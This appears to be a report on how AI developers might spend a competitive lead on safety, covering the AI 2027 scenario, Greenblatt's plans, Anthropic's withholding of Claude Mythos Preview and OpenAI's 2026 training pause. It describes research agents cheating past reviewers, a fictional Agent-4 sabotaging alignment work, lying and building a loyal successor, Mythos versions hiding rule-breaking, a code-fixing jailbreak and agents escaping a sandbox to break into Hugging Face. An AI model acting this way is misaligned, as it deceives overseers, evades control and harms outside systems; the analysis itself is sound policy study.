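Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but some agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that the study reports as its best came from these attempts. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, though, and a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring itself.

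### Whether alignment research is short of chips

Alignment researchers might not be able to make good use of 20 percent of a company's computing power, because good ideas and people who can have them may be scarcer than chips. At 2024 prices, a fifth of OpenAI's compute would have cost about 54 million dollars for each of the 25 people left on the Superalignment team.

The study of automated researchers gives this doubt some support. 1,601 training runs at half an hour each take about 800 chip-hours. The 40,000 chips in Epoch AI's lowest estimate for GPT-4.5 could supply that in little more than a minute. The agents also stayed close to published ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one approach. When Chen and colleagues made the agents propose more novel methods, the winning method did much better in the Petri audit on power seeking (taking harmful or covert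 steps to gain an advantage) and worse on sycophancy.

However, Leike's team was small and still ran out of chips. The automated researchers also blur the distinction between people and chips, because a company can now buy some research labour by the hour. They don't seem to need human ideas to start from either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human proposal and let the automated researchers choose their own first direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well.

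The experiments needed little computing power, partly because the faults were easy to produce and measure. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and researchers might need many long runs to observe it reliably. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A fifth of a company's chips may not be excessive for research that needs such long runs.

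More chips won't help much where nobody can tell a good result from a bad one. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. The developer would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing faults that already had tests, but they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

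People still have to decide which faults matter, build the tests and judge the work that no test covers. A developer that moves chips to alignment will therefore get more from them if it also moves researchers, as Anthropic did when it shifted staff to safety work in November 2026. William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, has suggested that a company with a big enough lead could go further and shift its effort from making models more capable to making models of a fixed capability more reliable.

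## Plans written in advance for using a lead

In 2023, OpenAI promised computing power to alignment research but didn't explain what it would do if it were ahead of its rivals and found that its best model was dangerous. Several researchers have since written plans for that situation, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a commitment that covers part of it. Most of these plans are clearer about how a developer would begin to slow down than about what it would do once its rivals caught up.

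### The slowdown in *AI 2027*

The most detailed plan is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional account, told month by month, of how an invented American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his co-authors drew on comments from more than 100 readers and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis in the roles of companies and governments. The story splits in October 2027 into two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it races on.

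OpenBrain's main rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company with half as much computing power. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of one of OpenBrain's models, and by August DeepCent is two months behind.

In September, OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The safety team finds signs that it is working against the company. When the team adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. The team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor, Agent-3. Company leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind.

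A whistleblower leaks the OpenBrain safety team's memo to the New York Times, and after a public outcry the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders, which votes 6–4 to slow down. At first OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running and only locks the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. Until then, according to a note by Kokotajlo and colleagues, it had about ten such researchers with relevant experience and access to the model. The enlarged team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about their research and catches them in contradictory lies. It concludes that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries so that it could build a successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts Agent-3.

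OpenBrain then introduces Safer-1, a model that reasons in readable English. Agent-4 had reasoned in strings of numbers that nobody could follow. Safer-1 is easier to monitor but much worse at research. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, a month of research with Safer-1's help yields as much progress in training methods as 20 months without AI, compared with 70 months for Agent-4.

By November DeepCent is catching up. The president shuts down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors and sells most of their chips to OpenBrain, using the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry for national defence. The competitors' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, while DeepCent has 10 percent.

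| Month | What OpenBrain does | Lead over DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Uses Agent-4 for its research | Two months |
| October 2027 | Shuts down Agent-4 and trains the weaker Safer-1 | Shrinking |
| November 2027 | Takes over its American rivals' chips | Shrinking |
| December 2027 | Works on a successor to Safer-1 | None |
| January 2028 | Has Safer-2, which is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October | About level |
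| February 2028 | Has Safer-3, with a multiplier of 200 against 150 for DeepCent's model | Small but growing |

OpenBrain therefore uses up its entire lead. By January it has a model that is no more capable than the one it switched off but is aligned with the company's goals. It gets ahead again only because of the merger. Without the merger's extra chips, OpenBrain would have been level with DeepCent in December with twice DeepCent's computing power instead of five times, and would have needed much longer to rebuild a lead.

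Even so, the extra time soon runs out. In April 2028 OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, Safer-4, and its researchers can't be sure the tests of its loyalty are sound, because AI systems wrote most of them. Some of the staff beg for more time, but DeepCent is again too close. OpenBrain's caution also doesn't make DeepCent's models safe. DeepCent suspects its model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling behind, so it adopts a quick fix that doesn't work. The story ends well for humanity partly because the American AI is stronger than the Chinese one and can strike a bargain with it.

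### The race ending, and what the story can prove

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, so the two endings differ by two members' votes. OpenBrain makes quick repairs that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers major concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them. In mid-2030, an AI that the American and Chinese systems designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. OpenBrain has a longer lead in this ending than in the slowdown but never spends any on caution.

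Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending to succeed, so the pair of endings isn't evidence that slowing down works. They wrote the race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then asked what would most likely have left humans in control from the same starting point. They say that the slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions and isn't what they would recommend. They also think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4 in the first place.

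The story is more useful as a list of what else has to go right if a developer has a lead of only two months. The safety team has to notice the sabotage, someone has to leak the memo, and the government has to be willing to take over five companies.

A two-month lead may be optimistic. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only one month behind. If OpenBrain had only a one-month lead, its competitors would have caught up at about the time it finished Safer-1, more than a month before it had a model it could trust. The government could still merge the companies, but a competitor one month behind would presumably demand more for its cooperation than one that had already lost.

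### Greenblatt's five levels of willingness

Six months after *AI 2027* came out, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) took a more general approach in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. He asked who would be willing to slow down and how much time that would provide for safety work, rather than telling one story. He also describes a Plan E, which the title leaves out.

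| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company | Little beyond the normal schedule, with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Plan C is for a company that has to act alone. The company spends its lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment and aims to hand off the safety work from people to AI systems quickly. Greenblatt accepts that this handoff may be "janky". The company needs one generation of AI that is trustworthy enough to continue the work, which is still hard but much easier than solving alignment for every future model in nine months.

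The slowdown in *AI 2027* begins with a two-month lead, the bottom of the range for Plan C, and becomes more like Plan B when the government steps in. Real leads also seem to be near the bottom of that range. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which would rule out a nine-month lead in most years.

Under Plan D, a small team gets as much alignment research as it can from the company's models and prepares for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. OpenAI's Superalignment team was in roughly this position, although OpenAI had promised something closer to Plan C.

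Greenblatt estimates the risk that AI systems take over at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and the gap reflects the extra years, better security, more investment in safety and everything else a more willing world would do. He nevertheless recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D. Plan A is much safer but needs a degree of international cooperation that may never arrive, whereas a few executives and employees can bring about Plan C.

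An AI developer would first have to want a plan for spending its lead on caution. Kokotajlo and colleagues got the impression from private conversations that most people at frontier AI companies don't expect to have to slow down at all.

### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

*AI 2027* was a forecast, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors promised to publish recommendations later. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the proposal, the United States and China would agree to slow down, and each would verify that the other was doing so. Companies in several countries would make their models more capable gradually, over perhaps a decade, and would be open about everything except the weights so that outsiders could check their work.

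In this plan the agreement provides the time, so no company needs a lead to be careful. The plan's openness would also shrink leads, because a rival that can read a developer's methods needs less time to match its models. In a race, a developer that published its methods would give up the months that Plan C depends on. The proposal also spreads power over many companies, whereas in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* a single project controls half of the world's AI computing power.

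The agreement would be hard to reach. In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a mutual slowdown in December 2027 but give up because neither government trusts technical checks to guarantee the other's honesty. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. The project also has a weaker plan, in which the United States pauses alone for a few months while AI is taking over AI research.

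The incentives to hold back may be stronger than they look. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses them in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence, 60 percent if your rival builds it first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. But if your rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, and winning the race may not be worth that.

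With these numbers, two governments that both care about extinction could settle into going slowly, and neither would gain by speeding up, so the race isn't a true prisoner's dilemma. But if one of them thinks the danger is imaginary, it will rush whatever the other does.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic committed to

OpenAI's 2018 Charter includes a plan for when another developer is ahead. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

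If OpenAI kept this promise, another developer would have more time for caution. Suppose a careful developer is two months ahead of OpenAI and five months ahead of the next company. If OpenAI drops out, the leader can spend five months on caution instead of two and still be first. Under the Charter, OpenAI would drop out voluntarily, unlike the competitors in *AI 2027*, which the president removes by law.

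But OpenAI would have to judge that a direct competitor was well-intentioned and careful, and that it had a better than even chance of success within two years. Few companies would readily accept either about a rival. The clause also doesn't cover the case where several developers are level, since none of them is clearly about to succeed first.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for handling dangerous models, whether the company pauses development depends partly on whether it has a lead. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer do so if it lacked a "significant lead" over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

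A reasonable argument for the condition is that if Anthropic pauses while a less careful company is level with it, that company will soon have the most capable model, and the world may be no safer. Kaplan thought unilateral commitments made little sense for the same reason.

However, leads between American companies are usually short. If a few months doesn't count as a significant lead, the policy will rarely require a pause. Anthropic also has to estimate its lead without seeing its competitors' unreleased models. It could overestimate those models and conclude that its lead is too small for it to stop, and outsiders couldn't easily show that it was wrong.

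The condition also gives a company that values safety a reason to race, because it must get well ahead before it can be careful. Carlsmith points out that if everyone races to gain a lead they can later use for caution, they may all end up without much of a lead. Anthropic can still do more than its policy requires, even if its lead is small.

### Whether a few months are enough

All the plans for a single developer assume that it can achieve something worthwhile in a few months. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this assumption in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend, and that finding methods that do would normally take a lot of trial and error, but that with superintelligence the first serious failure could kill everyone. They compare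 AI developers unfavourably with the operators of Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual, even though they neglected the manual. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it doesn't matter whether the leading company is careful, and the only safe course is for everyone to stop.

Carlsmith accepts that a developer spending its lead can delay only as long as the lead lasts, which may be very short. But he thinks even limited restraint can make a significant difference, since researchers can do the easiest and most valuable work early in a delay. He also offers a way to calculate how much a delay must lower the risk from misaligned AI to be worth it for people now alive. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. If safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year exposes the average person to a 0.75 percent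 chance of dying, so the delay must lower the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.75 percentage points. A three-month delay would have to lower it by about 0.2 points.

That is a low bar, but the calculation assumes that everyone stops. If a developer slows down alone, a more reckless rival may overtake it. Carlsmith's figures for the two countries can show how much this matters. Assume that the leader's model carries a 50 percent risk of extinction and the rival's 60 percent, and that a few months of safety work would cut the leader's risk to 40 percent. If *p* is the chance that the rival gets there first because of the delay, the total risk is 40(1 − *p*) + 60*p* percent. This is less than 50 percent as long as *p* is below one half, so the leader should accept a considerable chance of losing. But if the same months cut its risk only to 49 percent, *p* must be below about 9 percent,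 so the leader should slow down only while it is almost certain to stay ahead.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Carlsmith mainly about how quickly safety work reduces the risk. They think a few months would achieve almost nothing, while he thinks the first months could achieve quite a lot.

Researchers at Anthropic have described a procedure that could fit into a few months. They audit a model during training with several methods at once. If they find a sign of misalignment, they look for its cause, rewind training as far as necessary and retrain using what they have learned. If each round took two weeks, a developer with a three-month lead could make about six attempts.

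The value of those attempts depends on whether the training ever works. Suppose an audit passes every well-aligned model but also passes one misaligned model in ten. If half of the attempts produce a well-aligned model, the first model to pass will be well aligned about 91 percent of the time. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right and every attempt produces a misaligned model, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one of the six will pass and the developer will wrongly believe it has succeeded. Having more months would then make this mistake more likely, because the developer could make more attempts.

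Automation could allow more research to be done in the same number of months. In the story, AI systems do most of the intellectual work on Safer-2, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think that a few hundred of the best human researchers would have needed many years to do it alone. Chen and colleagues showed with small models that real agents can already find partial corrections for well-understood faults within 48 hours. But the story's Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at making models more capable, partly because success at alignment is harder to recognise and therefore to train for.

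A developer also has to decide when to spend its lead, since it can usually spend it only once. Carlsmith warns against imagining that a single pause will solve the problem and the race can then resume. He would prefer a check at every new level of capability. A company that used its whole two-month lead on one model would have none left for the next, as OpenBrain discovers when its staff ask for more time in April 2028.

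A few months may be enough to find out that alignment is unsolved, even if they aren't enough to solve it. In *AI 2027*, the extra researchers take only a few weeks to turn a circumstantial case against Agent-4 into proof that convinces the company's leaders. Under Anthropic's procedure, a developer that keeps failing in the same way should, as a last resort, change its plans and explain as clearly as it can why alignment seems out of reach. Yudkowsky and Soares think the main obstacle to stopping is that world leaders don't recognise the danger. Such an explanation from the leading developer might do more to persuade those leaders than another warning from outside the industry.

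## Release withheld: Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Developers have held back finished models mainly because of what might happen once the public had them, whereas most plans for using a lead deal with a model that has turned against its developer. In February 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2, a model that could write a passable page of text, too dangerous to release in full. It published a small version first, larger ones over the following months, and the complete model in November. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei led the research team that built it. OpenAI had no specific attack in mind. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi attributes the delay to general precaution, because nobody knew what would happen when people could generate text on demand. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, though he thinks the concern was reasonable at the time.

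Anthropic made a similar choice in the summer of 2022, when it had just finished training the first Claude. According to TIME, Amodei chose to do more internal safety testing instead of releasing it, partly because he didn't want to start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME. Amodei told the magazine in 2024, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it wasn't clear-cut. His doubt seems justified, because holding back Claude could prevent a race only if no other company was about to start one, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that same summer.

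### From February to June

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Because early signs during training had suggested that the model would be very capable, the company spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment before giving staff wide access, in case it damaged internal systems. This was the first time Anthropic had held such a review.

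The public learned of Claude Mythos Preview on 26 March, when Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft blog post about it in a publicly searchable data store. The company confirmed that some customers were already trying the model. On 7 April Anthropic formally announced the model and said it would not make it generally available. Instead, a limited set of partners would use it to find and repair flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

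The wait ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a newer model. Fable 5 gave the public a Mythos-class model with strong safeguards, according to thezvi's *AI #172*.

If Anthropic would otherwise have put the model on sale on 7 April, when it published the test results, caution accounts for nine of the 15 weeks between first internal use and general release. People usually describe the delay as four months long. iXBT's *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* reported that Anthropic had originally planned to release the model in February. But Amodei has written only that the company "first had" models of this class in February, and a developer that has just begun using an early version still has to finish, test and package it.

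### Why Anthropic held it back

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Criminals can use that skill to break into other people's computers, but the people who maintain the software can use it to repair the flaws, so Anthropic wanted the maintainers to have it first.

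Anthropic wrote in the system card that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from" its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version had taken effect on the day internal use began. The company judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, and thought the danger from new biological weapons would stay low even after a general release. The policy would apparently have allowed it to sell the model in April.

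By May Anthropic was giving more weight to another reason for withholding the model. The company wrote in its 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. A developer waiting for safeguards can release its model once they work, without waiting for the world to repair its software, which may take years. Anthropic released Fable 5 when it had stronger safeguards, although repairs had barely begun in much of the software it had examined.

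### What defenders did with the time

The partners included some of the largest technology companies, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Its terms restricted use to cybersecurity work. Anthropic committed $100 million in free credits and $4 million in donations, according to thezvi in *Claude Mythos #2*. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

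By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks released an update with over five times as many patches as usual.

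The Mozilla result is probably the best evidence that defenders gained from the delay. Mozilla controls its own code and sends updates directly to its users, so it could turn discoveries into repairs within weeks. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported these figures for high- and critical-severity flaws:

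| Stage by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14 percent of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If the unchecked findings are as reliable as the checked ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2 percent of them. The number of patches may be a little higher, since some projects fix flaws without announcing it. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

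Nine weeks is also shorter than the 90 days that researchers usually give maintainers to fix a flaw before publishing it. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on 7 April, the 90 days ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after the public got Fable 5.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier complained that maintainers had patched almost nothing, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy in May, because attackers can use a detailed description of an unpatched flaw, but that reason weakens as patches spread. After five months, the security company VulnCheck examined the public ledger in which Anthropic records its findings. It reported many discrepancies and found that the ledger's dates were misleading because Anthropic had updated it only twice, in bulk.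 VulnCheck still considers AI tools like Claude extremely valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

Defenders could do some of this work without the withheld model. Anthropic reported that businesses had used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for outside maintainers. A company that only needed to find ordinary flaws may have gained little from Mythos Preview, whose main advantage was in finding the most sophisticated ones.

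thezvi also noted in *AI #165* that unauthorised users from an online forum had gained access to the model, and Tech Trenches dates this to the day of the announcement. Defenders had a head start over most attackers, but Anthropic couldn't guarantee them one over every attacker.

### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic's own staff used the model heavily throughout. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), they used it for coding, generating data, research and development, training models, security, and building safeguards. The model often worked as an autonomous agent, sometimes with little human involvement, and could complete many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, though not always reliably. It could use computing resources but had no permission to manage access controls.

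Anthropic was therefore building its next models with the help of one that it considered too dangerous to sell. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet compress two years of AI progress into one, the threshold for automated research in its policy, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

Heavy internal use carries a different risk from public release. A model with access to a developer's code could sabotage safety research or corrupt the training data of its successors. Anthropic rated the overall risk of such actions "very low, but higher than for previous models". Earlier versions of Mythos Preview had occasionally broken clear rules to complete a task, and in rarer cases had seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic also found mistakes in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it thought were tolerable at this level of capability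 but would not be in a much more capable model.

Staff got the model after a 24-hour review, while the public waited 15 weeks. This difference makes sense if the danger is that outsiders will use the model to attack other people's computers, but the longer wait did not address the danger that the model would misbehave inside the company.

Anthropic continued to release other models during the delay, including Opus 4.7 in mid-April and Opus 4.8 later. In *AI #164*, thezvi wrote that Opus 4.7 was presumably the most advanced model available to the public. Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*, an opinion piece from May, described the company as racing to get Mythos ready for the market.

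### How much of a lead it gave up

On 21 October 2026, Amodei wrote on X that by delaying the release, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He did not say how many months. He argued that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense, and that many companies had secured their systems in time because Anthropic held it back. Thezvi reproduces the full post in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

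Amodei wrote the post to defend the company after Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised its conduct. He listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost, according to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. Because Amodei was defending the company, he had a reason to make both its lead and its sacrifice sound large.

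OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provides the best test of his estimate. OpenAI released it after Anthropic had finished testing Mythos Preview but before Fable 5 came out. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* gathered results for all three models:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in large codebases (SWE-bench Pro) | 77.8 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
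| Very hard academic questions (HLE, without tools) | 56.8 | 41.4 | 49.8 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 94.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Cyber tasks (CyberGym) | 83.1 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| Working exploits from 898 real flaws (ExploitGym) | 157 | 120 | not tested |
| Expert cyber tasks (UK AI Security Institute) | 68.6% | 71.4% | not tested |

The developers ran some of these tests under different conditions, so small differences mean little. Still, the results show fairly clearly that Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at software engineering but only slightly ahead, if at all, at hacking, the skill that led Anthropic to withhold it. GPT-5.5 produced more exploits against operating-system kernels, 22 to Mythos Preview's 12.

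In April, the UK institute tested both models on a simulated multi-stage attack. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. If that counts as a match, Anthropic's lead in hacking lasted at most about two months from when it began using Mythos Preview internally. The lead may have been even shorter, because OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before outsiders tested it. But Anthropic kept improving Mythos Preview while withholding it, and when the institute later tested a newer version, the model succeeded in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5.

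It is also uncertain whether Anthropic ever had an overall lead of several months. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi relays an analysis by the technology writer Ramez Naam that put Mythos Preview only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models on a general index. On Naam's reading, Claude models had previously been well behind. Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison was meaningful, while thezvi thought it probably was.

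Customers could buy Opus 4.8 before the delay ended, which limited the loss. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on most of the general tests in the table, so Anthropic gave up a larger lead over OpenAI but stayed ahead. On Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview scored 158.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, though the Opus score came from a small sample of 11. On Epoch AI's public index, 8 points correspond to about four months. If a point is worth the same on the internal version, the gap between the two models is about six weeks.

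So Amodei's statement is plausible if he meant the release lead, because Anthropic lost about two months in which it could have sold a programming model clearly better than anyone else's. The statement is less convincing if he meant the capability lead, because the company kept using and improving the model.

Chinese developers took longer to catch up. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview and six months after it announced the model. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so Z.ai can't make users keep the safeguards. For defenders, the arrival of such a model was a more important deadline than 9 June, and the months of restricted access were only the first part of their time to prepare.

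### Chips and publicity

Anthropic may also have held back Mythos Preview because it would have been hard to serve widely. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg article, reports that the model was large and expensive and that the company was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, expected developers to keep more of their best models private for reasons that included scarce computing power, economics and competitive advantage as well as safety.

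The free credits are weak evidence against a shortage. At list price, the 100 million dollars in credits equals about 4 percent of the 2.4 billion that Anthropic spent on computing power to serve customers in the first half of 2026, so a company short of chips could still have provided them. The limits on what partners could do are better evidence for Anthropic's explanation. A company whose only problem was scarce chips could have raised the price until demand fell to what it could serve, and let buyers use the model for anything. Anthropic instead chose organisations that maintain important software and allowed them to use the model only for security. The shortage probably reduced the revenue Anthropic gave up by being cautious, since it could not have sold unlimited access anyway.

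Bloomberg also suggested that withholding the model would make it harder for Chinese companies to copy it through distillation, training one model on another's answers. Amodei wrote in October that distillation was generally not a major commercial threat to Anthropic, though he considered it a danger to national security.

Schneier thinks Project Glasswing was "a fantastic PR move" and that the press repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Tech Trenches complains more broadly that Anthropic's warnings this year keep coming close to product launches or financing events. Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares at the start of June, about a week before it released Fable 5. Tech Trenches concedes that it can't prove the timing of the warnings was deliberate.

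Mythos Preview's capability was real, though a model that frightens governments and banks is also good advertising, and Mint expected the attention to help Anthropic repair its relations with the Trump administration. In the UK institute's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, and researchers at Berkeley measured its lead in ExploitGym. In June Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, though that is a second-hand account. thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that the largest technology and security companies cooperated with Anthropic, and that an invented danger would have quickly backfired. Schneier's objection is stronger against the claim that Mythos Preview was unique, because GPT-5.5 came close enough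 within weeks to show that the danger didn't come from one company's model alone.

Publicity may also have spread the practice. OpenAI gave selected users a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Anthropic's announcement. It was less capable than Mythos Preview, but OpenAI released it in much the same way. Anthropic's announcement can't fully explain that decision, because OpenAI had already started a pilot programme to give defenders such tools first.

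### The suspension in June

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. In *AI #173*, thezvi recounts that on Friday 12 June the White House imposed export controls that shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted because of a jailbreak it had learned of from Amazon. When officials telephoned Amodei, he tried to explain why he saw no need to switch the model off, and they complained that he wasn't taking the matter seriously.

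The jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix code. Fable refused direct requests to attack a server, but it would repair vulnerabilities in code that a user supplied. An attacker could work out the flaw from the repair and exploit it in unpatched copies. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 easily found the same weaknesses in the demonstration. The government said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Thezvi considers a fix impossible, because a model that writes secure code must be able to recognise insecure code. On the seventh day of the suspension, he put the chance of it ending by 1 July at slightly under 50%.

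Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview and decided when to stop withholding it. It opposed the June suspension, which it couldn't end alone and which took a product away from people already using it. Any lead Anthropic lost while Fable 5 was offline therefore resulted from government action and shouldn't count as lead the company gave up for caution.

The dispute also shows a limit to what the earlier delay could achieve. If thezvi is right, extra months of work on safeguards could make hacking with Fable harder but could never completely separate using it to repair flaws from using it to attack them. Defenders would then have gained most from patching flaws before 9 June, because attackers can't exploit a patched flaw even if the safeguards fail.

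## Training paused: OpenAI in August and September 2026

Holding back a release doesn't protect anyone from what a model does during training and testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking skills escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code for other developers. They also broke into four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI then halted part of its training, the first time it had done so for safety reasons. In September it halted more training after another agent reached the internet.

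OpenAI had a second reason to slow down in August. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous models, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had adequate safeguards. Astra had played no part in the July break-in. By 1 September OpenAI had tested Astra further and concluded that it was the company's first Critical model (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

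### What stopped in July and August

OpenAI described the first restrictions on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and gave further details in September.

| What OpenAI restricted | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet-connected tools in research clusters | From about 20 July, until OpenAI cleared each workload | Cleared workloads, under tighter controls |
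| RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, probably from about 20 July | Other research, work on products, tests of the new safeguards |
| The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Work with Astra outside the most secure environments | From 7 August, until each workload had moved | Astra work that already met the requirements; work with other models |

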